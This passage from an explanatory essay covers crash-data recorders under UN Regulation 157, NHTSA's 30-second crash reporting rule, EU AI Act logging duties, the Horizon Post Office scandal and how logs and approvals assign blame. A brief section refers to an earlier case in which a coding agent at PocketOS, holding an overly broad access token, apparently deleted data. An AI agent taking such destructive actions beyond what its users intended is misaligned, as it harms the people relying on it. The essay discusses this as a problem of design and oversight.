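Event data recorders are not required to show whether driver assistance was on. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires some cars to have a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The regulation covers systems that drive by themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

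| | Event data recorder | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To show how the car moved in a crash | To show whether the driver or the system was in control |
| Typical entries | Speed, accelerator or throttle, brake | Switching on and off, requests to take over, overrides, emergency manoeuvres, failures |
| Reasons for an event | No | Yes, such as "override by steering" or "driver not available" |
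| Period covered | Seconds around a crash | All use of the system, until new entries overwrite the oldest |
| Date and time | Not part of the UN standard | To the second, accurate to within one second |
| Software version | Not its purpose | Identifiable for every entry |

When two entries have the same time, the recorder must also show which came first. This helps in disputes about the last moments before a crash, because the recorder's clock can be wrong by a second. An entry also marks the moment when the crash triggered the event data recorder, so investigators can line up the two sets of data. They must be able to retrieve at least the last 30 seconds of DSSAD entries before that moment. The data must survive a crash and a loss of power, and the manufacturer must protect them against tampering. The automated driving system can't switch on unless its recorder is working, which addresses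 one excuse in the earlier model of a silent carmaker, that no log ever existed.

In the motorway example, the DSSAD would store the request to take over, the switch-off and the reason for each. The event data recorder would store the braking. The regulation doesn't require an entry for the stronger warning, for where the driver was looking or for when the software first detected the roadworks. It also doesn't require a record of the objects the car detected or the path it planned, the kind of data at the centre of the dispute in the Key Largo case.

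Access to the recorded data depends on national law. The carmakers' association OICA complained to UN regulators about this in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), adding that some countries wanted further data, such as location. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them. A UN forum has since endorsed general guidance on these recorders, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advise on the data that a broader UN regulation on automated driving should require.

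Regulation 157 wouldn't have helped in Katy or Key Largo. It doesn't cover Level 2 systems, and the United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

### Why US crash reports look back 30 seconds

The United States instead requires companies to report certain crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a manufacturer must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts as having it on. The report is due within five days of the company hearing about the crash. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

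The window matters because driver assistance often switches off just before an impact. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, and found that Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, on average. If the rule counted only systems that were on at the moment of impact, many crashes like these would be missing from the data. A carmaker could also truthfully say that Autopilot was off when the car crashed, and many people would take that to mean the driver had been driving all along.

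This finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to escape blame, although some commentators have treated it as evidence of that. It is an average, so Autopilot may have stayed on until the impact in some of the crashes, and NHTSA didn't explain in its summary why Autopilot switched off. A system might switch off because the driver grabbed the wheel, emergency braking took over or its software could no longer handle the situation. With a 30-second reporting window, investigators don't need to know the motive, because switching off just before a crash no longer keeps it out of the reports.

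The 30-second window makes the reports less accurate. At 100 km/h, a driver who switches the system off and crashes 25 seconds later has driven manually for more than half a kilometre, but the crash still counts. A report is therefore a reason to check the log, but it doesn't show that the software caused the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in.

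The 2022 investigation also shows how hard it is to judge whether a driver had enough time. Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, which helps Tesla's case. But in nine of the eleven cars with suitable data, Autopilot gave the driver no alert about paying attention until the final minute before impact, and in four of those it gave none during that entire period of use. All eleven cars had detected hands on the steering wheel, so these drivers could truthfully say they had done what the system checked for.

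NHTSA summarised a larger set of Tesla crashes and found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of 109 cases and for less than two seconds in eight. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or did not brake at all. Most drivers seem to have had time to react, and the system had often failed to make sure they were watching.

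The reporting rule could discourage manufacturers from keeping good records. A manufacturer whose cars send it detailed data learns about most crashes and has to report them, while one whose cars record little may never find out. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the manufacturer with better data may therefore appear to have more crashes. Manufacturers may ask to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders need all three to judge who was to blame. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) questions how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

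Some commenters on the rule in 2026 wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA refused, saying that verification would delay the reports and that requiring tamper-proof logs in cars was outside the scope of a reporting rule. It does investigate some crashes itself, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### The EU's logging duties for AI systems

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers have the same duty for the logs they control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also assign human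 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check their compliance.

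Even then, many of the disputes described so far would fall outside these rules. Cars have their own approval rules, and a general coding agent like the one at PocketOS would not normally count as high-risk. The duties to keep logs also cover only logs that a provider or deployer controls. At PocketOS, that would have excluded the cloud host, Railway, which held the best evidence but had neither built nor deployed the agent.

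Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly lets companies decide what to record, as long as the logs help to identify risks and monitor the system. Only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, does it specify what logs must include: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary technical logs are not enough for work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do or check what. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and AI systems.

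Proof of human oversight has the same problem. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says companies often point to an organisational chart as proof. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, what they could decide, what should have prompted them to step in and whom they could alert. Those details would also help an employee whose employer blames him for not stopping a system he had no authority to stop.

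### Designs that leave less to argue about

Logs help after the harm, but better design can prevent both the harm and the dispute, and Regulation 157 contains several examples. According to UNECE, the car must show clearly when the system is driving and must signal when it switches off. The driver must be holding the steering wheel to turn the system off, and can't do so by accidentally brushing a button. Once the system is off, the car can't automatically switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which might leave the driver thinking that the car was still doing everything. These rules make honest mistakes less likely and make it easier to test a driver's claim that he thought the car was driving.

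The regulation also gives the driver time to respond by having the system keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. The system must strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, it may begin an emergency stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless there is a serious failure. Ten seconds won't be enough for every driver, particularly one who has fallen asleep, so the car must also check throughout the journey that the driver is available.

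Under the regulation, pressing the accelerator beyond a set threshold immediately triggers a request to take over, so a driver can't keep overriding the system while assuming that it is still responsible. The system may also weaken or ignore an input that is about to cause a collision, which could help a driver who hits the wrong pedal. But the driver could then complain that the car ignored them, so the DSSAD has to record every time the system weakens or ignores an input.

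The most useful design choice for AI agents is often to limit what they can do. If the access token at PocketOS had been narrower, for example, nobody would have had to argue about the agent's judgment. When an agent needs to delete things, a delay before the deletion becomes final gives people time to notice a mistake.

An approval is useful only if the person can assess the request. The window in the earlier example could have shown the message "Delete 41,200 files, including 2,300 contracts? You cannot undo this." The person also needs enough time. If an employee has to approve 200 actions a day and needs three minutes to check each one properly, the checking alone takes ten hours. An employer that sets such a quota makes proper checking impossible, even if it carefully logs every approval.

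Some employers may want employees to click "approve" mainly so that they can blame them later. One test is to slip in requests that a careful reviewer should reject. If reviewers approve 95 of 100 such requests, their approvals are a weak safeguard and weak evidence against any one reviewer. An employer that knows this and still tells a court "our employee approved it" is shifting blame strategically, even though the statement is accurate.

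### Horizon and the danger of trusting one party's record

Better records can also harm innocent people, and the strongest evidence of this is the British Post Office scandal. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon reported a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes and businesses.

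In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Some of these changes could look as if the subpostmaster had made them. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

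Although Horizon was not AI, it led to the same kind of dispute, in which subpostmasters blamed the system and the organisation that controlled it blamed the subpostmasters. The subpostmasters couldn't inspect the system and generally didn't see Fujitsu's list of known errors. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

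Some Post Office staff probably believed the records, so many of the early accusations may have been honest mistakes. That explanation gets weaker with time. In July 2013, a barrister working for the Post Office advised that an important expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs and failed to tell the courts. The convicted subpostmasters did not learn of this advice until 2020.

When a crime is rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the people a system implicates are innocent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 subpostmasters steal, and that a bug creates a false shortfall for 2% of the 9,900 honest ones. The system then reports 298 shortfalls, and 198 of the people it implicates (66%) are innocent. In the earlier model of a lying driver, a check always finds the truth, but with a record like this one, more checking would produce more wrongful convictions.

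A hash chain would have preserved false shortfalls along with real ones, so it wouldn't have solved the main problem. Separate accounts and signatures would have helped expose Fujitsu's remote changes. The subpostmasters also needed access to the error reports, an independent expert and a second source of evidence, such as bank records or till receipts. Drivers similarly need evidence that doesn't depend on the car's electronics, such as a pedal camera. Courts should be more sceptical of a log if the company that produces it will lose money whenever the log is wrong.

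### Privacy, cost and selective logging

Detailed control records can expose private information. Data about a driver's eyes could reveal an illness, and a log of everything an employee types to an agent could include private messages. Regulators have left out some data for this reason. The UN standard for event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the car's identification number, its location and any information about the driver. Countries can also require that DSSAD data retrieved after a crash show only the time before the crash, without the date or anything that identifies the owner. Investigators usually know those details anyway, so removing them does little to hinder an investigation.

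The financial cost depends on how much detail the record includes. UN regulators considered requiring a DSSAD to hold 2,500 entries, or about six months of use, which would need very little storage. Reporting crashes also takes little time. NHTSA estimates that its order takes 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours each. Video and full agent logs need far more storage, and reading them after an accident can cost more than storing them.

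A company can also design a log that records mainly other people's mistakes. A carmaker might store every moment when the driver looked away but not the objects that its software failed to recognise. Every entry would be accurate and the hash chain intact. To prevent this, regulators can require matching entries for both sides. A company that records when it warned the driver would also have to record when its software first detected the danger. Drivers and employees could propose what the log should record before anyone knows whom those entries will help.

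### Whether recording changes behaviour

In the earlier model of a driver at fault, a good log deters lying by making a check likely enough that the driver is better off telling the truth. Research on recording has mostly measured whether people behave more carefully rather than whether they lie less. Wouters and Bos (2000), in *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, compared vehicle fleets with and without recorders and estimated that the recorders cut accidents by about 20%. The drivers knew about the recorders, and their employers could read the data. If that estimate is right, recorders are valuable even if they never expose a lie, but the study doesn't show whether the drivers who still crashed gave more honest accounts.

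Experiments with police body cameras have produced conflicting results. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned police shifts in Rialto, California, and found about twice as many uses of force on shifts without cameras as with them. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran a much larger experiment with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. Officers in Washington may already have expected bystanders to film them. If that explains the difference, new logs will change behaviour most where people expect nobody to find out what happened. An employee might expect this when approving an agent's commands without reading them.
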